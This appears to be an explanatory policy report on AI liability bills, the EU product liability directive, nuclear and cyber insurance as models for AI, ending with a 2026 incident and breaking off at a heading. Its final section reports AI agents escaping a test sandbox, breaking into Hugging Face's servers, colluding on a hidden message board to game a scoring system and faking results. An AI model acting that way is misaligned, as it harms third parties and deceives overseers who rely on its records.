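The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One would impose strict liability for catastrophes, and the other would apply product liability law to frontier models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would have to pay if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a model capable of such harm.

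Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Careful testing, a clean audit and compliance with industry practice wouldn't be defenses either. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when they have no access to the evidence inside the companies' labs.

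If several developers had contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the others. Companies that only use the model, build products on it or rent out computing power would be exempt under this bill but could still be liable under other laws. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift their liability to these companies or make users give up their rights. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering the injury. The state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

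The institute's bill is almost the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which would have protected developers once the harm exceeded $1 billion. Under the institute's bill, victims would usually have to prove negligence after a $900 million accident but not after a $1.1 billion one. That is a better way to deter large accidents. However, the bill leaves out Weil's punitive damages, so a developer would still have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay.

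The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) has no such threshold, so one injured person could sue. It would settle an open question by declaring frontier models products and their developers manufacturers. The victim would have to prove that the model was defective, for example because of its design or because the developer failed to warn of a danger it should have known about. A developer could escape liability by proving that someone else caused the harm by altering the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning, or extra training for a particular use, wouldn't count as such an alteration.

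The product liability bill does more than the strict liability bill to discourage flattering evaluations. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would have to consider whether the developer's testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence". It would look at whether the red-teamers had enough time and access, whether anyone tested the controls under realistic conditions, and whether the developer repeated its tests after a major change. A weak test could therefore help the victim's case even if the model passed it. A good audit would help the developer, but following regulations or voluntary standards would not by itself defeat the claim.

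Developers would also have to keep their test results for at least six years. If they failed to produce them, the court could assume the missing records would have hurt their case.

Treating a model as a product may leave some harms uncovered, though. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability usually covers things a company has sold or distributed, so it may not apply to a model that is stolen or that its developer uses only internally. The institute's strict liability bill covers development and training as well as release, so it would more clearly apply if a model escaped during a test and caused a catastrophe.

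### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would create a similar right to sue in federal court and covers nearly all AI systems, not only frontier models. Victims could sue a developer for negligent design, a failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Bexis notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are flaws in a single copy of a product. This probably matters little for AI, since copies of a model are normally identical.

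According to PolicyRisk, the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act would treat a violation of a safety law as a defect, and a jury could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself. A developer would have some protection from strict liability if a company using its system had made a major unauthorized change to it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill mentions no defense for passing an audit. States could keep stronger protections, and victims could sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

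The bill would also let a victim collect from the company that deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Large customers would then have a reason to ask about a developer's finances and safety tests before using its model. But a small business could have to pay for harm caused by a defect it had no way to detect.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a bill that would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers and displace state AI regulations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm described it.

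*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on one of two newer proposals about AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Existing federal hacking law generally requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally, which is difficult to show if an agent broke into a computer without being told to.

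Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Trahan also co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits without shielding developers from lawsuits, so the two proposals could work together.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the elections of November 3, 2026. Any bill that it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The AI LEAD Act will also lose one of its two main sponsors, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

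### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

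The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

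Passing an audit is not a defense. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the law required the harmful feature. A company would have a defense if a rule forced it to use a particular chemical that turned out to be toxic, but not if it chose the chemical itself, even if an inspector had approved the product.

A second defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. A developer therefore can't use this defense for a danger that an existing test would have revealed, even if it never ran the test. For software, the relevant period can extend beyond the release date, because the manufacturer may still control updates. However, the defense could discourage developers from inventing better tests, since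 a new test might make more defects discoverable.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers injuries, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to personal property and data. It doesn't cover business losses, so a bank couldn't use it to recover money lost in a cyberattack. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

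In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people suing under national negligence laws. It would have allowed courts, in some cases, to presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and others outside the scope of the product rules must therefore rely on laws that differ from country to country.

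| Proposal or law | What the victim must prove | Effect of passing an audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model strict liability bill | The model caused catastrophic harm | None | Available for states to adopt |
| Model product liability bill | A defect caused the harm | Evidence, but not a defense | Available for states to adopt |
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | No defense in the committee's summary | Expires on January 3, 2027 unless passed |
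| EU directive | A defect caused the harm, with help from presumptions | Evidence, but not a defense | Applies from December 9, 2026 |

### Causation, misuse and open models

Under strict liability, a victim must still prove that a particular model caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that more care by the developer would have prevented it. Under negligence, a victim who shows that the developer skipped a test must also show that running it would have prevented the injury, which Weil argues is hard because AI models are so opaque.

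Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In one American case, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a crew member who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. Ramakrishnan worries that judges might be less generous about causation under strict liability, because they wouldn't need to hear about the developer's carelessness.

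Misuse is a more difficult objection. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and steals from a crypto wallet. It would be strange to make the developer pay for the theft just because its model taught programming well. Strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. But a court would then have to distinguish the ability to carry out cyberattacks from the ability to find flaws in software, which defenders also use to protect it. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could do this sensibly only by weighing risks against benefits, which negligence law already does.

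The institute's strict liability bill relies mainly on the size of the harm, which avoids the problem of classifying abilities and excludes the crypto theft. But if a criminal used a harmless email tool to spread a virus that did $2 billion of damage, the tool's developer could be liable, provided it controlled a frontier model and a court considered its contribution close enough to the harm.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make both problems worse. A company that runs its model on its own computers can keep records of how people use it, but the victim of an attack with a downloaded model may never learn which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore encourage developers to release models openly, because victims would find it harder to win lawsuits. Under negligence, a developer would have to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury would consider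 the open release careless.

The bill makes developers of open models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, even if someone else has modified the model. The rule doesn't help a victim who can't identify the model, and it could discourage releases that let independent researchers study a model's safety.

### Useful models that people might lose

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument against strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the benefit. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicine are worth $100 million to society but earn the developer only $10 million, and wrong answers do $20 million of harm even when the developer takes every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million and probably remove the feature, which would cost society $80 million. Under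 negligence, a developer that took those precautions wouldn't owe damages, so it would keep the feature.

Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidize beneficial AI instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a developer could take a general subsidy and still remove the risky feature, so the government would have to reward individual AI abilities, which would take a lot of expertise.

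The institute's bill avoids much of this problem because it applies only to catastrophes. But it counts deaths over any 12-month period, including separate deaths involving different models from the same developer. A health chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 100 deaths in a year while preventing thousands, and its developer would still be strictly liable. Limiting the death threshold to single events, or to deaths with a common cause, would better serve the bill's purpose.

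### Harm too large or too late to pay for

Negligence can give a company with limited assets a better incentive to take care than strict liability, as the worked example showed. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence also gives the company's lawyers a stronger argument for better testing. They can tell executives that it might save the company from bankruptcy after a catastrophe, whereas under strict liability they could say only that it makes the catastrophe less likely.

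Weil's proposed punitive damages are the main answer to this objection, but they have the limits described above. They also require deciding how much harm is too much for a developer to pay for. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. His paper used a threshold of $1 trillion, but he would start lower and raise the figure for a developer that could prove it had more coverage.

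Lawsuits may also come too late to change anything, because if AI improves very quickly, much more dangerous models may arrive before the first cases are finished. Weil therefore prefers legislation, which can set out in advance what companies will owe. He concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability can't easily deal with a race. If one company's new model pushes its rivals to hurry, a court is unlikely to make that company pay for the accidents its rivals cause.

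### Test records as evidence against the developer

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at most partly solve the problem of developers avoiding tests because the results could be used against them. The developer would be liable whether or not it was careless, so a plaintiff wouldn't need to show that it knew about a danger. But a record of that knowledge could still lead to punitive damages or persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. It could also help prove causation by showing that the model was capable of the attack that harmed the victim.

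These records do little damage to a developer that can fix the problems it finds. In the worked example, the fix always works, so there is no accident and no lawsuit in which to use the test results. The records can do more damage when a safeguard only reduces the danger, because a developer that tests carefully and releases the model with some remaining risk may leave victims with better evidence than one that hardly tests at all.

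The institute's product liability bill and the EU directive let a court draw conclusions in the victim's favor if a developer withholds records. The bill also lets a court count poor testing against the developer, which reduces the advantage of having no records. But both rules apply only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral experts with legal authority, must also make sure that developers investigate the dangers of their models beforehand.

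## Compulsory insurance: nuclear power, cyber cover and AI

Lawsuits make a developer pay only after an accident, which may be years away. An insurer can charge for the same risk every year, starting now. In the worked example, even a developer with few assets tested its model if insurance was compulsory and the insurer could see the test results, but no developer did so if the insurer charged them all the same rate. The effect of compulsory insurance therefore depends largely on what real insurers can find out. American nuclear insurers send engineers into power plants, while cyber insurers mostly rely on questionnaires.

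### How the United States insures reactors

In the 1950s, American power companies largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has extended to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the scheme works today.

The owner of a reactor is liable for all harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. This arrangement, which lawyers call channeling, gives victims one party to sue and requires only one group of insurers to cover the risk. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must waive most of its legal defenses, so victims generally don't have to prove that the owner was careless.

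The Act requires the owner to buy as much private cover as it can get "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" (quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*). The required amount is currently $500 million for each site.

If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally. They pay nothing into this second layer beforehand. After an accident they would owe up to $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total, but no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. Collecting the full amount could therefore take seven years.

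A 5% surcharge on the second layer brings the total to about $16.3 billion, which caps the industry's liability for one accident. Congress would have to decide whether victims got any more.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and later settled a lawsuit over economic losses, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs out of the $140 million of private cover available at the time, and no accident has reached the second layer of cover.

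### Inspections, ratings and premiums

A single pool of private companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the liability cover. Its nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants, and it can add a surcharge to a plant's premium based on what they find. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. This suggests that the ratings reflect how safe the plants are.

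INPO sends its own teams of experts to grade each plant. It keeps the grades confidential, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited has taken them into account when setting premiums, so a poor grade can cost an operator money. The company is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and covers damage to the plants themselves. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of such cover at each site to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a reactor after an accident.

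The second layer gives the industry a reason to run such a system. If the owner of a single reactor caused a $16.3 billion accident, it would pay about $166 million, or 1%, of the victims' compensation. The owners of the other reactors would pay almost all the rest, however safe their own plants were. The threat of paying victims therefore gives each owner little reason to be careful but gives them all a strong reason to watch the worst-run plant.

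An insurance premium also reflects the insurer's estimate of risk. In 2025, the average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its $500 million of liability cover. If the whole premium went towards accidents that used up the cover, it would imply about one such accident per site every 450 years. Insurers must think these accidents are less likely than that, because premiums also pay for smaller claims, inspections and profit.

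Trout describes a 1981 study that similarly worked backward from premiums. It found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the latest government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 study of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth. This is good evidence that people with money at stake can estimate a rare disaster more honestly than official experts, although insurers also tend to charge high prices for anything new, which may have helped them here. After inflation, the pool offers little more cover than it did in 1957, so the insurers have never risked much money on their estimates of the worst accidents.

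### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy because it saves the industry from paying the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

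Supporters reply that the scheme guarantees money for victims, who might wait longer or get nothing through ordinary lawsuits. The scheme has also cost taxpayers little so far. This is a good argument if victims would otherwise have to sue a power company that goes bankrupt.

But the Price-Anderson Act also protects companies that could pay much more than their share. Under ordinary liability, a power company with $10 billion in assets and one reactor might lose everything, but under the Act it owes victims about $166 million. The Act therefore relies much more on inspectors and regulators than on the fear of lawsuits to make individual plants safe. It would be a mistake to cap AI developers' liability in the same way without requiring similar inspections.

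### Cyber insurance: cover without inspection

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft, is a more discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer.

Cyber insurers usually assess a company with a long questionnaire. The answers might show that the company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but not whether it is set up properly. Insurers therefore base most premiums on revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security often gets no discount. Better assessments exist, but brokers and customers push for quick, easy ones. An insurer that insists on inspecting a company's computers may lose that customer to a competitor that only sends a questionnaire.

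Competition also discourages insurers from helping customers become safer. Trout cites a 2022 article, also called *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, by the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. They point out that if one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium the following year and profit from the first insurer's spending.

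Poor data made all of this harder. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Hackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not reliably predict new ones. Insurers failed to anticipate a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and premiums then doubled or tripled for many customers.

Cyber insurers learn less than they could from the attacks they cover. They supply lawyers to oversee the investigation, and according to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place, in case the findings come up in a lawsuit. An insurer may therefore not know whether the security measures it requires work.

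The most serious problem for honest evaluation is that a liability insurer saves money when victims can't prove what its customer did wrong, as well as when the customer does less harm. An AI insurer might therefore advise a developer to have its lawyers run every safety test and to write down as little as possible. Trout considers this the worst way insurance can fail as regulation, and favors strict liability partly because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

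Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Cyber insurance has also usually been profitable. Even in 2017, the year of the destructive WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers price the market as a whole fairly well, but concedes that it is weak evidence of how well they price individual companies. An insurer can charge hospitals the right amount on average without knowing which ones are secure, but then its premiums give no hospital a reason to improve its security.

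### Trout's two-step test

Trout tries to explain why insurance makes some industries safer and not others. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could profit from a legal requirement to buy AI insurance, although it didn't fund the research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist disclose that Dattani, AIUC's co-founder, is on the board of the evaluator METR and that Kvist, its chief executive, used to work at Anthropic.

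The first question is what stops companies from taking enough care already. If lawsuits and customers gave a company the right incentives, insurance could only weaken those incentives by paying for its mistakes. The second question is whether insurers would actually inspect the companies they cover, set conditions and price the risk.

On the first question, Trout finds the most room for improvement in preventing AI catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. Customers complain when a chatbot invents facts, so competition pushes developers to fix the problem. But a developer gains little business by making its model slightly less likely to help cause a disaster.

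Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers couldn't pay for a catastrophe, but concluded that this mattered less than other pressures. No company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that much without it. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they are in a race that they think could decide the future of humanity. Safety research is also expensive and helps rivals that didn't pay for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

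This account is plausible, but it weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance. If $20 billion in cash wouldn't slow a company down, a premium of a few hundred million dollars probably wouldn't either. The insurer would have to change the developer's behavior mainly by inspecting the company and refusing to cover an unsafe model.

On the second question, insurers make the most effort when they have a few large customers, specialize in one industry and could lose a lot from one accident. They struggle with deliberate attacks, fast-changing technology and harms that take decades to appear. Frontier AI has features from both groups, so the law's design matters greatly.

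### A bad mandate and a better one

Trout compares two ways to make AI companies buy insurance.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms it covers | Many, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Banned |
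| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own | Only outside insurers with strong credit ratings |

Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete for the new market. With only $100 million at stake on each policy, they could set a rough price and wait to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest developers could satisfy the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers nobody else. The premiums would stay within the developer's corporate group, and no outsider would have a reason to question the developer's tests.

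Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have too much at stake to wait for claims, but the ordinary market probably couldn't supply the cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Trout expects the market to fail beyond about $500 million. Even if an insurer would cover $2 billion at 10%, the premium would be $200 million a year.

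Trout therefore proposes that governments encourage frontier developers to form a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make the insurance industry form a pool if the developers refuse. The mutual would return its surplus to the developers, so they would all benefit from safety research that reduced claims. They could also lend it engineers who understand frontier models, expertise that ordinary insurers lack. The mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly, so no developer could switch to a more lenient insurer.

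Trout acknowledges that a monopoly insurer, which would cover every developer, might not want anyone to invent a better safety test. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice, so if a better test existed, they could expect all the insurer's customers to use it. Strict liability would remove this reason to keep standards low.

Rival developers might also find it hard to run a mutual together. Owners of nuclear plants can share safety lessons without giving much away to competitors, but a frontier developer would be reluctant to show a rival's engineers how its newest model works. The members of a mutual with only five developers could also go easy on each other. The mutual would need its own permanent inspectors, and a regulator should sometimes repeat their tests.

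### Can an insurer price AI risk?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can estimate the largest AI risks. There are few past accidents to learn from, models change quickly, and experts don't agree on which safeguards work.

Trout gives three replies. A government agency would face the same uncertainty. An insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude premium, based on how widely a company deploys its models, would discourage it from deploying them too fast.

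The third reply doesn't help with truthful evaluation, because a premium based on the size of the business is the same whether the developer tests its model well or badly. The second is more promising, but the insurer must still know which tests are worth requiring, because if it required the wrong test, developers would learn to pass that test.

Past disasters suggest that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they are watching for and badly with those they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. Afterward, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout suggests that the law could make AI insurers search systematically for new threats. This task was easier for nuclear insurers, who mainly had to understand how a reactor can release radiation. An AI insurer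 would have to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that escape control and perhaps threats that nobody has identified yet.

### What insurers were selling in 2026

In 2026, most of the insurance industry was trying to avoid AI risks rather than price them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude losses involving AI, and state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's SB 813, sponsored the CSIS report, which recommends licensing the kind of auditors that Fathom promotes.

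Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that, by November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. But most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, Rosanes (2026) reported that September in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Such policies might cover an AI accident, but the customer may have to go to court to find out. They also give a developer no reason to test, because the insurer hasn't charged for the risk.

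Specialist insurers cover AI, but only for small amounts. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC requires its customers to hold a certificate under its own safety standard, and outside testers examine these customers every quarter. This arrangement is better than an ordinary certificate because AIUC loses money if the tests miss a danger that leads to a claim.

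Frontier developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion, five times that amount, and that its insurance didn't pay for the whole settlement. Anthropic warned investors in the filing that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can cover. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers they would own themselves.

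Insurers also struggle to learn about the newest models. Anthropic, for example, restricts its Mythos model to approved users because of the model's hacking abilities. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The restrictions may be sensible, but while they are in place an insurer would need a legal right to examine the model before covering its developer.

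The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured were exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market will grow as it did for cyber. They may be right that cover will be available. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and it grew without insurers learning to inspect their customers well.

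CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a scheme for AI catastrophes like Price-Anderson, the nuclear insurance scheme. An industry report that AIUC helped write suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by a shared pool in the low tens of billions. With five developers, a $20 billion pool could cost each of them $4 billion after an accident, compared with $158 million per reactor under Price-Anderson. That would give each developer a much stronger reason than reactor operators have to care about the others' safety.

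CSIS points out that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. A reactor accident mostly harms the surrounding area, but a flaw in one widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurers normally rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time.

### When an insurer wants the truth

The worked example can show how much an insurer must have at stake before it looks for the truth. Suppose it can accept a certificate based on the weak test, or spend $20 million on the careful test and require the developer to fix any danger it finds. If L is the most the insurer would pay after an accident, the careful test saves it money if

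L > T / (d(s₁ − s₀)r)

where T is again the cost of the test, d the chance that the model is dangerous, s₁ and s₀ the shares of dangers that the careful and weak tests catch, and r the chance of an accident. With the example's numbers, L must exceed about $1.4 billion.

| Maximum payout | Fall in expected claims from using the careful test | Fair premium for a known, unfixed danger |
|---|---|---|
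| $50 million (AIUC's maximum) | $0.7 million | $5 million |
| $300 million (OpenAI's reported cover) | $4.2 million | $30 million |
| $2 billion (Trout's suggested minimum) | $28 million | $200 million |
| $20 billion (about the most a company can buy) | $280 million | $2 billion |

An insurer with $50 million at stake will accept a certificate based on the weak test, because the careful test would cost $20 million and save it less than $1 million. It may still want the certificate to be evidence of safety, but it won't pay to find out whether the weak test missed a serious danger. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would pay for the careful test.

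Even then, the developer might not fix what the test found just to lower its premium. The fix costs $600 million, while leaving the danger in place would add only $200 million to the premium. If the developer had little else to lose, the maximum payout would have to exceed $6 billion before the saving on the premium alone made the fix worthwhile. With less cover than that, the insurer would have to refuse to insure the model until the developer fixed it. This works only if the law bars uninsured releases and the developer can't find a more lenient insurer.

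An insurer has more reason to investigate if its customer would be liable regardless of the findings, and if a court would hold missing test records against that customer. A large sum at stake isn't enough to make an insurer investigate if the findings would mainly help victims win in court.

Finally, insurers usually keep what they learn about their clients to themselves. INPO keeps its grades of nuclear plants confidential, and a developer might be more open with an insurer that kept its findings confidential too. But the public and other developers would then learn little about the danger. One compromise would be to make AI insurers publish each developer's premium and report serious dangers to a regulator. Outsiders would know from a sharp rise in one developer's premium that something was wrong, without learning how to misuse its model.

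## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face: what followed an actual harm

Most laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to know how they work after an accident. The closest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents that should have stayed inside an isolated test system reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to find ways to cheat on the test. They obtained some private data and later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

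At the time, no American law required OpenAI to hold a certificate or pass an outside audit, so it had no such credential to lose. The attack also fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to California.

### What followed, and what triggered it

| Date in 2026 | Consequence | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack | Harm |
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | Harm |
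| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Harm, and concern about its next model |
| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Harm |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research publish an investigation | Harm |
| September 25 | OpenAI announces another pause | A further loss of control |
| October 1 | News breaks that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers | What they said or shared |
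| October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety incidents and marketing claims |
| By early November | Members of Congress propose new liability for what AI agents do | Harm |
| November | OpenAI publishes new safety rules | Harm, and the risk of more |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Harm, misleading statements and broken policies |

Harm triggered most of these consequences, although OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was communicating in ways it shouldn't and that agents had reached the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed the problems it could see, and the tests resumed because the people in charge of the response didn't know how significant the earlier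 observations were. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of these signals.

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 is weak evidence that it would have volunteered the news, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier. Accounts also differ on how OpenAI found out. In August, OpenAI said that its own security monitoring had raised an alarm on July 19 and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

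The states moved quickly. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wanted OpenAI to keep everything relating "in any way" to the intrusion. Such a demand makes deleting records risky but doesn't require a company to create any. Alabama's subpoena followed about three weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

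OpenAI may have imposed the most expensive consequence so far on itself. In August, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and the company reported "significant cost and delays". It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests and training runs that involve tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

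OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. In November, it published stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI must review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These rules are voluntary, and no outside party can fine OpenAI for relaxing them, though an attorney general could argue that breaking a published promise misleads the public.

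### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR employees and a collaborator from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted, and that METR took no payment. The team received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. It hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before publication, so the two accounts are at least partly independent.

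The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, reports that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring system. Some also tried to disguise their cheating. More than 7% of the records contained results that agents had faked, though the fakes were easy to spot. An auditor who relies on such records will have to check that the model hasn't altered them.

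The investigation was unusually open about the models, but the agreement with OpenAI limited it to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, mostly between July 7 and July 13. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate, all of which a regulator would want to know.

### What California alleges

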